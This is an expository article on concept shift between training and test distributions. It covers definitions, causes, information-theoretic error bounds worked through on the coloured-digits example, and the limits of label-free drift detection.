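# Detecting and handling concept shift between training and test distributions

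## What is concept shift, and how does it differ from other changes in data?

Concept shift is a change in the relation between the inputs of a prediction problem and the correct answers. In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples, each pairing an input X (an image, a patient's record, an email) with a label Y (what the image shows, the diagnosis, spam or not spam). The standard theory assumes that the cases a model is later used on come from the same source as these examples. Often they don't, and accuracy falls. Under concept shift, it falls because the correct prediction for the same input has changed, so even a model that had learned the old relation perfectly would give wrong answers, or at least wrong probabilities.

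The training distribution is the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X,Y), behind the training examples. The test distribution is the one that the model faces afterwards. Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of the label among cases that share an input. A classifier estimates P(Y|X). The same joint distribution also factors into P(Y) P(X|Y). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) recommends this factorization for problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

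Covariate shift is a change in P(X). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to classify cartoons of them. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. Label shift is a change in P(Y), the label frequencies, while P(X|Y) stays fixed. An example is a model that diagnoses influenza from symptoms, built in an autumn with few cases and then used in an epidemic. Far more patients have influenza in the epidemic, but the disease causes the same fever and cough as before.

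Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of the outcome Y given the inputs X. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) uses the example of food stamps, a US benefit that helps poor households buy food. States have different eligibility rules, so a model trained in one state to predict from household attributes who receives the benefit can be wrong about an identical household in another state.

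### One name, several meanings

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found "changing environments", "fracture points" and "contrast mining" all used for much the same thing, and even a definition of covariate shift under which P(Y|X) changes. They proposed defining concept shift narrowly, as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed or, where the label causes the input, a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed. A 2025 paper on models that estimate what students know, *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift*, still defines "concept drift" with P(X) fixed.

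At the other extreme, the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) counts any change over time in the joint distribution as concept drift, including a change in P(X) alone, also called "virtual drift". *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) reserves "real drift" for a changed target concept, with or without a change in P(X), and lists "class drift", "concept shift" and "conditional change" as synonyms. Other authors write "conditional shift". Recent work often simply names the factor that changes, as in the "Y|X-shifts" of *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines concept shift by a change in P(Y|X) but applies the term mainly to new classes (such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs), which are a different problem with its own methods.

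From here on, concept shift means any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) changes too. The narrow definition is simpler, but it excludes cases where both change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set these cases aside, partly because they thought them rarer and partly because they considered them "impossible to solve". But *Learning under Concept Drift* reports that the two changes occur together in many real applications, so a definition that excludes them would be of little use to someone whose model has just failed.

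The broad definition also has a gap, because P(Y|X) can only be compared before and after for inputs that occur in both distributions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that outside this overlap one of the two conditional distributions can take any value without contradicting the data, so the average difference between them has no definite size. For example, if a model learned only from adults, we cannot tell from the data whether the relation is different for children, because the training distribution has no relation for children to compare with.

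### Why the relation changes

Probably the most general cause is a variable that affects the label and that nobody recorded. Call it U. What a model can learn from the recorded inputs is then an average over the values of U:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(U=u|X) P(Y|X,U=u), summed over the values u

A missing variable can cause concept shift even when the underlying rules are the same. Suppose a model predicts from income alone whether a household receives food stamps. Among households at a certain income, 90% of those with high medical bills receive food stamps, and 20% of the others do. In a region where half of these households have high bills, the model learns a probability of 55%. In a region where a tenth do, the correct probability is 27%. The probability of receiving food stamps at that income differs between the regions only because the mix of households does.

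Reddy and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that the kind of shift a hidden variable U produces depends on where it acts. If U affects only the inputs, and the inputs determine the label, then P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. If U affects only the label, which then produces the inputs, the result is label shift. If U affects both, then label, covariate and concept shift can all occur at once. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* attributes the prevalence of concept shift in tabular data to missing variables; in image recognition, where people label pictures consistently, changes in P(X) dominate. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The relation between picture and label tends to be stable when annotators produce the label by looking at the picture, but there is less reason to expect that when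 the picture is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy.

Biased selection of the training data has the same effect when the selection depends on the label. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, illustrate this with a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, trained only on patients who complained of chest pain. The model overestimates cholesterol at every blood pressure. Suppose half of all people with a given blood pressure have high cholesterol, and 20% of those with high cholesterol but only 5% of the others come in with chest pain. Then 80% of the patients in the training data with that blood pressure have high cholesterol.

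Selection that depends only on the recorded inputs does not cause concept shift, because it changes which inputs appear but not the distribution of labels at each input. For example, a lender learns who defaults only among the applicants it accepted, a problem that Moreno-Torres and colleagues note is known in the industry as reject inference. If the lender decided from the application form alone, P(Y|X) stays the same wherever it accepted anyone, but it may change if a loan officer also used impressions that were never recorded.

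Sometimes the labelling rule itself changes, as when a legislature moves an eligibility threshold or a company redefines what counts as spam (an example from *Machine Learning Q and AI*, a textbook by Sebastian Raschka). This is the most literal form of concept shift, and collecting more data under the old rule does not help with it.

People also adapt to the model. Spammers and network intruders look for whatever the current filter lets through, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe that this can cause any kind of shift. Once spammers start to copy the wording of invoices, an email that reads like an invoice can no longer be assumed safe. Deploying the filter helps cause this change, so a filter can fail after release even if it passed every test beforehand.

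### Label shift usually brings concept shift with it

Covariate, label and concept shift sound like separate boxes, but they overlap. Go back to the influenza model, and suppose that 90% of influenza patients have a fever against 10% of the other patients. In autumn, 10% of patients have influenza. By Bayes' rule, the probability of influenza given a fever is

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

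In the epidemic half of all patients have influenza, and the same calculation gives

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Influenza and fever have not changed, and P(X|Y) is the same as before. But P(Y|X) has risen from 0.5 to 0.9 for every patient with a fever, which is concept shift by the definition above. Federici and colleagues give the general rule, which is to multiply the old P(Y|X) by the ratio of new to old label frequencies, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplication leaves P(Y|X) unchanged only in special cases, chiefly when the input already determines the label with certainty. The best decision can also change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues plot two overlapping bell curves, one per class, and show that the best cut-off between them shifts when the classes go from equal to an 80/20 split.

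The marginal distributions are also related, since P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over P(X). *Machine Learning Q and AI* therefore notes that a change in either P(Y|X) or P(X) normally changes the label frequencies, unless both change and the effects cancel. They cancel exactly in the coloured digits below.

### Environments, representations and units of information

An environment, written E, is a recorded source or condition of the data, such as a hospital, a region or a year. Differences between the training environments are often the only advance evidence of what may differ later. A representation, written Z, is the set of features that a model computes from the input X and uses to make its prediction. P(Y|X) can change while P(Y|Z) stays the same, if Z leaves out the part of the input whose relationship to Y changed. A change in P(Y|Z) between training and test is called latent concept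 shift.

Several diagnostics for concept shift come from information theory. Their values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log P(y), measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.325, and a coin with two heads has 0.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log (p(y)/q(y)), is the average log-probability lost by predicting with q when outcomes follow p. It is zero only when p and q are the same. Treating a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as fair loses 0.368 nats per toss on average, while treating a fair coin as one that lands heads 90% of the time loses 0.511, so the divergence depends on the order of p and q.

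Mutual information, I(Y;Z), is the amount by which knowing Z lowers the entropy of Y. For example, if half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half land tails 90% of the time, knowing which kind a coin is (Z) lowers the entropy of its toss (Y) from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats.

Conditional mutual information, I(Y;E|Z), measures how much information the environment provides about the label once the representation is known. Suppose Z records only whether an X-ray shows a certain shadow, and two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients who have it. If 90% of these patients have pneumonia in one hospital and 10% in the other, the pooled figure is 50%, and each hospital's distribution diverges from the pooled one by 0.368 nats. If half of all patients have the shadow, and the pneumonia rate among the rest is the same in both hospitals, then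 I(Y;E|Z) is half of 0.368, or 0.184 nats. It would be zero if P(Y|Z) were the same in both hospitals. Reddy and colleagues use this quantity, conditioned on either X or Z, to measure concept shift.

### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small artificial example from MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits, by colouring each digit red or green. The numbers here follow the version by Federici and colleagues, which swaps the two colours without changing the accuracies.

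All ten digits are equally common, and the two training environments are the same size. In every environment, the label is 0 with probability 0.75 for the digits 0–4 and 0.25 for the digits 5–9. The colour depends on the label and the environment. For label 0, the probability of red is 0.9 in the first training environment, 0.8 in the second and 0.1 at test. For label 1, it is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. Colour is a spurious feature because its relation to the label in the training data reverses at test.

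A classifier that uses only the colour, and answers 0 for red and 1 for green, is right 90% of the time in the first training environment and 80% in the second, so 85% overall. At test it is right 10% of the time. A classifier that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time in both training and test, so anyone who picks the model with the higher training accuracy will pick the colour classifier.

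Ordinary training does the same. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a neural network on the pooled data (empirical risk minimization, or ERM), it reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. No rule based on colour and digit can be expected to exceed 85% in training, so the network presumably memorized some of the random labels.

Multiplying out the probabilities shows what happens to each kind of picture:

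| Picture | Share in training | Share at test | P(label 0) in training | P(label 0) at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 0–4 | 33.75% | 15% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Red, 5–9 | 16.25% | 35% | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Green, 0–4 | 16.25% | 35% | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Green, 5–9 | 33.75% | 15% | 0.06 | 0.75 |

The last two columns show the concept shift. The shares of the four kinds of picture also change, so there is covariate shift, and under a strict reading of the narrow definition this example has no concept shift. A check on P(Y) would find no change because the label frequencies stay at one half. A check on the colours alone would also find no change, because half of the pictures are red both in training and at test. All four kinds of picture occur in both distributions, so overlap is not a problem.

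P(Y|Z) reverses between training and test if the representation Z is the colour, but stays the same if Z is the digit. The training data contain only one hint about which is safe to use. Red goes with label 0 at a rate of 0.9 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, while the digit's relation to the label is the same in both.

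## How does concept shift enter a representation, and how much error does it force?

A model's exposure to concept shift depends on which features it keeps. Federici and colleagues measure that exposure in nats and derive from it a minimum error for any model. They then apply the same reasoning to the features a model computes.

### Splitting the shift in two

Put the training and test data into one pool, and let T record which of the two each example came from. T is simply an environment variable with two values. If the two distributions are identical, an example says nothing about T. If they differ, the example gives something away, and I(XY;T) measures how much. The input and the label can be taken one at a time:

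I(XY;T) = H(T) − H(T|X,Y)
= [H(T) − H(T|X)] + [H(T|X) − H(T|X,Y)]
= I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X)

Seeing a case's input X lowers the uncertainty about whether it comes from training or test (T) by I(X;T), the covariate shift. Seeing its label Y as well lowers that uncertainty by a further I(Y;T|X), the concept shift. The label adds information only if the same input goes with different labels in the two distributions.

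Splitting the same total with the label first gives I(Y;T) + I(X;T|Y). In the influenza example, the second term is zero because influenza causes fever equally often in autumn and in the epidemic. With equal numbers of patients from each period, the change in label frequencies contributes all 0.102 nats. Splitting the total with the input first gives 0.059 nats of covariate shift (more patients have a fever) and 0.043 nats of concept shift (the probability of influenza given a fever changes).

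All these values depend on the mix of training and test data in the pool. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, fixes the mix at half and half. With this mix, if the inputs have the same distribution in both halves and each input has only one correct label, the concept shift divided by 0.693 is the fraction of inputs whose label has changed. For example, a new spam policy that reverses the label of one email in ten produces a concept shift of 0.069 nats.

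### Why concept shift forces an error on every model

Let q(Y|X) be the probabilities that a model assigns to the labels. The model's training error is the average of the KL divergence D(P_train(Y|X) ‖ q(Y|X)) over the training inputs, and its test error is the average of D(P_test(Y|X) ‖ q(Y|X)) over the test inputs. This error is the avoidable part of the loss. A model that assigns a label 75% probability when the true probability is 75% has zero error, even though it will often be wrong about individual cases.

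The proof starts from the pooled distribution P_pool(Y|X), which is what someone would estimate who had all the data but not T. Write s_train and s_test for the shares of the two data sets in the pool. As in the example with the two hospitals, the concept shift is the average divergence from the pooled distribution:

I(Y;T|X) = s_train × (training error of P_pool) + s_test × (test error of P_pool)

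Now replace P_pool with any other model q. For a case with input x and label y, the loss changes by log(P_pool(y|x)/q(y|x)), whichever distribution the case came from. Averaged over the whole pool, this change is the KL divergence of P_pool from q, which is never negative. So no model has a lower weighted error than P_pool:

s_train × (training error of q) + s_test × (test error of q) ≥ I(Y;T|X)

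Let α be the smaller of the two shares. Neither share exceeds 1−α, so replacing both with 1−α can only make the left side larger. Dividing by 1−α then gives the bound of Federici and colleagues:

training error + test error ≥ I(Y;T|X) / (1−α)

If a model fits the training distribution perfectly, its training error is zero, so its test error must be at least the full bound. The bound doesn't depend on the architecture, the training method or the number of examples. A larger network or more data from the old source may help a model fit the training distribution more closely, but neither lowers the bound.

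With no training error, the weighted version requires the test error to be at least I(Y;T|X)/s_test. If the test data make up a third of the pool, that is three times the concept shift, whereas the simpler bound gives only one and a half times. When the shares are equal, the simpler bound is exact: it becomes 2 × I(Y;T|X), and a model that predicts the pooled probabilities attains it. Since the shares in the calculation can be chosen freely, there is little reason to accept a looser bound if one has the data to reweight.

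The bound applies only to the sum of the training and test errors, so a model could still be perfect on the test data and bad on the training data. It also concerns errors in predicted probabilities, not in yes-or-no answers. If a patient's chance of having a disease rises from 60% to 90%, this concept shift makes some error in the model's probabilities unavoidable, but the best answer is still "yes", so accuracy need not fall.

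### Information loss and latent test error

Most models first compute features Z from the input and then predict the label from Z. Their test error therefore has two possible origins, and Federici and colleagues separate them:

test error = I_test(X;Y|Z) + average of D(P_test(Y|Z) ‖ q(Y|Z))

The first term is the information loss, which is the information the input still holds about the test label once the features are known. The second is the latent test error, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the correct ones for those features. The equation is exact if the encoder always computes the same features from the same input. If the encoder adds random noise, the right side is an upper bound.

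The two terms require different repairs. Refitting the last step of the model on labelled test data can reduce the latent test error, but it cannot recover information that the encoder discarded.

The lower bound carries over if Z replaces X throughout. The latent training error and the latent test error together are at least I(Y;T|Z)/(1−α), so latent concept shift forces an error on every predictor that uses those features. Federici and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction. It uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint and never exceeds 0.693 nats. For a given value z of the features,

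√JS(P_test, q) ≤ √(i(z) / 2α_z) + √(D(P_train ‖ q) / 2)

Here i(z) is the concept shift among the cases with that value, and α_z is the smaller of the training and test shares among those cases. The overall α can't be used because a value that is common in training may be very rare at test. The bound follows from the triangle inequality. The square root of the JS divergence behaves like a distance, so the distance from the test distribution to the model is at most the distance from test to training plus the distance from training to the model. Latent concept shift limits the first of these two distances, and training error limits the second. If both are small, the model must be nearly right at test wherever its features occur in both distributions.

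The switch to the JS divergence is needed because the latent test error can be infinite, and no finite multiple of the concept shift could then bound it. Suppose every red picture in training has label 0, so a model gives label 1 a probability of zero for red pictures, but a few red pictures at test have label 1. The latent test error is then infinite, while I(Y;T|Z) stays below 0.693.

### The coloured digits by hand

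Take the two training environments together as the training data and add a test environment of the same size, so that the shares are two thirds and one third. Half of the pictures are red in both distributions. A red picture has label 0 with probability 0.85 in training and 0.1 at test. In the pool the probability is

2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.6

The entropies of these three distributions are 0.423, 0.325 and 0.673 nats. Knowing T replaces the pooled entropy with the average of the other two:

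I(Y;T|colour) = 0.673 − (2/3 × 0.423 + 1/3 × 0.325) = 0.673 − 0.390 = 0.283

Green pictures are the mirror image and give the same value, so the latent concept shift of a colour representation is 0.283 nats. For the digit, the probability of label 0 is 0.75 or 0.25 in training and at test alike, and the latent concept shift is 0. For the full picture, the same calculation runs over the four combinations of colour and digit. Given the picture, the average entropy of the label is 0.547 in the pool, 0.354 in training and 0.277 at test, so

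I(Y;T|colour, digit) = 0.547 − (2/3 × 0.354 + 1/3 × 0.277) = 0.219

Now consider models that reproduce the training probabilities exactly for the features they use. The colour-only model gives label 0 a probability of 0.85 for every red picture, when the correct figure at test is 0.1. Its latent test error is

0.1 × log(0.1/0.85) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.15) = −0.21 + 1.61 = 1.40

The table adds the information loss, and a model that ignores the picture and always says 50%.

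| Features used | Latent concept shift | Information loss at test | Latent test error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.283 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Colour and digit | 0.219 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Digit | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| None | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

Both models that use colour do far worse at test than the model that ignores its input. The digit-only model also has some error because it cannot use colour, which is informative at test if you know that its meaning has reversed.

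For the colour-only model, the lower bound on the sum of its latent errors is 0.283/(2/3), or about 0.42 nats. The actual sum is 1.40, all of it at test. The weighted bound is closer, requiring an error of at least 0.85 at test. The rest of the gap exists because the model's predictions are not a compromise between the two distributions. With equal shares of each distribution, the exact minimum for any model that sees only colour is 0.64. To reach it, a model would have to give red pictures label 0 with probability 0.475, which is close to a coin toss.

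The digit-only model does very well in the same comparison. Measured against the full picture, its errors are 0.208 in training and 0.286 at test, for a sum of 0.494. No model can bring that sum below 0.492, however it uses colour and digit.

### Dropping a feature can lower or raise the shift

Federici and colleagues describe a general case with two features, in which

0 = I(Y;T|X₁) ≤ I(Y;T|X₁,X₂) ≤ I(Y;T|X₂)

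X₁ is the digit and X₂ is the colour. The concept shift is 0.219 for the full picture. A model that drops the colour reduces it to 0, while one that drops the digit increases it to 0.283.

Although the digit was not the source of the problem, keeping it reduces concept shift because it gives information about T. Red pictures mostly show low digits in training and high digits at test, so a red 7 is more likely to come from the test data than a red 2. Colour alone gives no information about T. The chain rule splits the total shift into covariate shift and concept shift. For the full picture, these are 0.064 and 0.219 nats. For colour alone, the total is the same, but all 0.283 nats are concept shift. Dropping the digit therefore moves 0.064 nats from covariate shift to concept shift.

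This can happen with any encoder. Features computed from the input cannot reveal more about T than the input does, with or without the label, so I(ZY;T) ≤ I(XY;T). Applying the chain rule to both sides and rearranging gives

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;T|X) + [I(X;T) − I(Z;T)]

The bracketed term is the covariate shift that the encoder removes. An encoder can increase concept shift by at most this amount, and for colour the increase equals the full amount.

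*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example that starts with no concept shift in this measure. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 otherwise. The test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 otherwise. A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is right on both sets. Suppose an encoder adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the test inputs. Both sets of features then have the same distribution, spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in training the upper half has label 1, while at test the lower half does. Any answer a classifier gives for a feature value is therefore wrong in exactly one of the two distributions, so its two error rates always add up to 100%, and a classifier that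 is perfect in training is wrong on every test case.

With equal shares, this encoder turns 0.693 nats of covariate shift into 0.693 nats of concept shift, the largest amount possible. Zhao and colleagues directed the example at a popular family of methods that make features look alike across data sets, a property called independence. Such an encoder would satisfy the methods' objective perfectly, with no training error and no visible difference between the two sets of features.

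So "use fewer features" is poor general advice, and Reddy and colleagues argue for adding features in tabular data. They consider features that neither cause the label nor result from it, but carry information about a hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the label. In the food stamp example, a record of medical bills, or even of something correlated with them, would account for part of the difference between regions. They prove that, under their assumptions, adding such features lowers I(Y;E|Z). The coloured digits do not contradict this, because the label causes their colour and the theorem does not cover features caused by the label.

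Their experiments on real data offer some support. Across eight tabular data sets, XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, averaged 69.9% accuracy in new environments when it used only a conservative selection of features that cause the label. It averaged 76.7% with a wider set that included all plausible causes and 77.0% with every available feature, so most of the gain came from the plausible causes. When a larger set of features improved accuracy, the estimated concept shift fell in about nine cases out of ten.

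The accuracies are better evidence than the estimates. Reddy and colleagues report a concept shift of 2.118 for the food stamp data, but a yes-or-no label cannot carry more than 0.693 nats of information. Their figures are also inconsistent with each other. By the chain rule, covariate shift plus concept shift should equal I(XY;E), and so should label shift plus the change in P(X|Y), but the first sum is 2.226 and the second is 0.156. If the other three figures are right, the concept shift is about 0.05. The direction of the changes may still be informative, but their size probably is not.

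### Where the two distributions do not overlap

In the example by Zhao and colleagues, I(Y;T|X) was zero before the encoding only because no input occurred in both distributions. If an input occurs only at test, it determines T by itself, so its label adds no information about T. The input therefore contributes zero to I(Y;T|X) whatever its label is. The lower bound stays valid in such cases, but it may be uninformative.

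Partial overlap causes a milder version of the problem. The concept shift can be no larger than the uncertainty about T that remains after seeing the input:

I(Y;T|X) ≤ H(T) − I(X;T)

Oda concludes that a small concept shift next to a large covariate shift is inconclusive, and that a decision based on it should wait. In his experiments, he moved two data sets apart without changing the relation between inputs and labels. He then compared I(Y;T|X), the measure of concept shift, with a score computed by training a model on each set and testing it on the other. The score rose from 0.001 to 0.346, falsely indicating concept shift, because the models were extrapolating beyond their training data. I(Y;T|X) correctly stayed within 0.002 of zero, but where the sets no longer overlapped, it would have stayed at zero even if he had reversed every label.

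The same caution applies to representations. Suppose that every X-ray from a new hospital has the hospital's name in one corner, and that the encoder keeps the name as a feature. I(Y;T|Z) is then zero, however different the new hospital's patient outcomes are. Sufficiency, the property that P(Y|Z) is the same in every environment, holds only because no value of Z occurs in both environments, which leaves nothing to compare. Low latent concept shift is therefore reassuring only when there is also evidence that the features overlap.

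Chen and Xia try to get around the restriction by comparing neighbours. They use optimal transport, the cheapest way of moving one distribution onto another, to pair each training input with test inputs close to it. Their concept shift is the average difference between the label distributions across these pairs, which has a definite value even without any overlap. It also gives an upper bound:

test error ≤ training error + a × (covariate shift) + b × (concept shift)

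The covariate shift here is the transport cost, and the constants a and b depend on how sharply the model's output and the loss can change. The error in this bound can be the ordinary error rate. For the colour-only classifier, the transport pairs red with red and green with green, so the covariate shift is zero. The label probabilities differ by 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, and b is 1. The training error rate is 0.15, so the bound is 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90, which is exactly the share of test pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

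Chen and Xia also computed the bound for trained networks, using the features before the last layer as inputs. The bound followed the test error closely on coloured digits. On PACS, a collection of images of objects in different visual styles, it was much too high but rose and fell with the error.

This definition assumes that each training input is close to its test partner. If the two inputs differ and the relation between X and Y is steep between them, their labels may differ even though P(Y|X) never changed, and the measure counts that difference as concept shift. Chen and Xia found large concept shifts between enzyme families in data on heat stability, and blamed them for the failure of thousands of competitors to make accurate predictions for unseen families. They may well be right, but where families share few inputs, the measure can't distinguish a changed relation from a steep one.

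## Can concept shift be detected without labels from the new distribution?

Detecting concept shift without labels from the new distribution requires further assumptions. Label-free monitoring is still attractive because labels often arrive late or cost too much, while the inputs and the model's outputs are available immediately and for free. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) estimates that having people check just 0.5% of tweets for hate speech would cost $50,000 a day.

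### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

A label-free monitor can use the labelled training data, the unlabelled test inputs and anything computed from them, such as the model's predictions, confidence or internal features. The training data are drawn from P_train(X,Y) and the test inputs from P_test(X), and neither distribution involves P_test(Y|X). For a given P_train(X,Y) and P_test(X), the monitor is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm whatever P_test(Y|X) is.

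If P(X) has not changed, the test inputs have the same distribution as they would without the shift, so a monitor that uses only unlabeled inputs raises alarms at its false-alarm rate. If that rate is 5%, it flags 5% of these concept shifts, however large they are and however many inputs it uses. Suppose a company starts counting newsletters as spam on Monday. The same mix of emails arrives, and the filter gives the same answers with the same confidence as the week before, but it is now wrong about every newsletter it lets through.

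Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested CALD, their own label-free monitor, on ten data sets. They left the inputs alone and permuted the class labels, so that the correct answer for one class became that of another. The model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a shifted batch gets a more alarming score than an unshifted one, where 0.5 is chance. On nine of the ten data sets, the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without the shift.

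The exception was Covertype, a data set on forest types, where the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the rise to CALD responding to a change in the inputs. The experiment sampled test cases class by class, so relabelling them slightly changed which inputs it drew.

The individual values are rough, since the experiment used only two random seeds and one data set had an AUROC of 0.88 even without a shift. But the argument above guarantees the outcome for any monitor that uses only inputs. Solozobov got the same result on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. When he changed only the labels, measures of the model's scores, inputs, uncertainty and confidence did not change at all.

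### When the inputs change as well

In the coloured digits, a monitor that uses only colour cannot detect the shift, because red is as common at test as in training. The distribution of full pictures does change, as red falls from 67.5% to 30% among the digits 0–4 and rises from 32.5% to 70% among the digits 5–9. Fifty pictures of the digits 0–4 are enough to detect this, since about 34 of them would be red in training, give or take 3, but about 15 at test.

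This change alone does not show that the label relation changed. Imagine a second test set with exactly the same pictures, in which each kind of picture keeps its label probabilities from training. It has covariate shift but no concept shift. Multiplying out the shares gives these accuracies:

| Classifier | Training | Actual test set | Imagined test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 10% | 74% |
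| Digit | 75% | 75% | 53% |

Nobody can tell the two test sets apart without labels. The digit classifier is far better on one and the colour classifier is clearly better on the other, so the unlabelled pictures aren't enough to choose between the classifiers.

The same problem affects any attempt to predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs. Without an assumption about P(Y|X), the correct labels could match all of the model's answers, none of them, or any fraction in between.

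With the right assumption, the picture is very different. Suppose we know that the digit's relation to the label is the same as in training, and that the colour depends only on the label. Let a and b be the probabilities of red at test for labels 0 and 1. The shares of red among low and high digits then give two equations:

0.75a + 0.25b = 0.3
0.25a + 0.75b = 0.7

The solution is a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, which is exactly the reversed relation, and we found it without any test labels. But we had to assume that the digit is the stable feature, which is what we wanted to find out.

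### What label-free methods measure

Label-free methods differ in what they compute from the inputs, and in the assumption that connects the result to the model's errors.

The most direct method is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. A common choice of statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of inputs within each set to the similarity between the sets:

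MMD² = (average similarity within training) + (average similarity within test) − 2 × (average similarity between training and test)

The similarity of two inputs x and x′ is typically exp(−‖x−x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. For the coloured digits, if we set it to 1 for two pictures with the same colour and digit group, and 0 otherwise, MMD² is 0.14 for the full pictures and 0 for the colours alone.

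To test whether a value is too large to be due to chance, the usual method is to shuffle the two sets together many times and recompute it each time, which is slow for large data sets. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) avoid the shuffling in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. They split the data into batches, measure how far new batches and older reference batches lie from the training data, and compare the two sets of distances with a t-test.

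With enough data, a good two-sample test detects any change in P(X), and many such changes are harmless. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every such test gave a highly significant result, but none of the results mattered in practice. When Nguyen and colleagues compared monitors on natural shifts, an MMD test detected six of seven harmful shifts at least 91% of the time, but it also raised an alarm every time for five of seven harmless ones. In one of the harmless shifts, a move to female respondents in an income data set, accuracy rose by 9.4 points because fewer of the women had a high income, so "low income" was more often the right answer.

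A change in the inputs is more informative about a model's error if P(Y|X) is known to be fixed. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, point out that the labelled training data then show where the model does badly, so a monitor can check whether more inputs now fall there. This is useful for covariate shift, but it assumes no concept shift.

If P(X|Y) is fixed instead, as in label shift, the model's outputs can reveal a concept shift. Take the influenza example again, with a model that simply predicts influenza for patients with a fever. In autumn, 18% of patients have a fever. In the epidemic 50% do, so the share p of patients with influenza must satisfy

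0.9p + 0.1(1−p) = 0.5

This gives p = 0.5, and the probability of influenza given a fever has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose instead that influenza has stayed at 10% and another virus is going around, so that 46% of patients without influenza have a fever. Half of all patients again have a fever, but the probability of influenza given a fever is now 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. The same unlabelled data are therefore compatible with both a large rise and a large fall in this probability.

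Other methods use the model's uncertainty. Sethi and Kantardzic track the share of inputs that fall in a classifier's margin, the region near its decision boundary where it is least certain, and raise an alarm when that share changes. On ten data sets, four of them from computer security, their method raised far fewer false alarms than monitoring the inputs directly and performed about as well as a detector with all the labels. It relies on harmful changes moving cases into or out of the margin. This is plausible for spammers who edit their emails until the filter lets them through, but the method can miss changes that leave the model confidently wrong.

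A model's average confidence estimates its accuracy, and the estimate is correct if the model's probabilities still hold at test time. The next table applies these measures to two models of the coloured digits that reproduce the training probabilities exactly. Both models give the same answers because the digit never outweighs the colour. The table counts an answer as "uncertain" if the model's confidence is below 70%.

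| Measure, training → test | Colour only | Colour and digit |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% → 10% | 85% → 10% |
| Share of "label 0" answers | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| Average confidence | 85% → 85% | 85% → 74% |
| Share of uncertain answers | 0% → 0% | 32.5% → 70% |

None of the label-free measures changes for the colour-only model. Two of them change for the other model, but its average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 74%, which would be right for the imagined test set, where the label relation is unchanged. Cobb and Van Looveren give a related warning about monitoring only the features a model has learned to use, because information that was useless in training may matter later.

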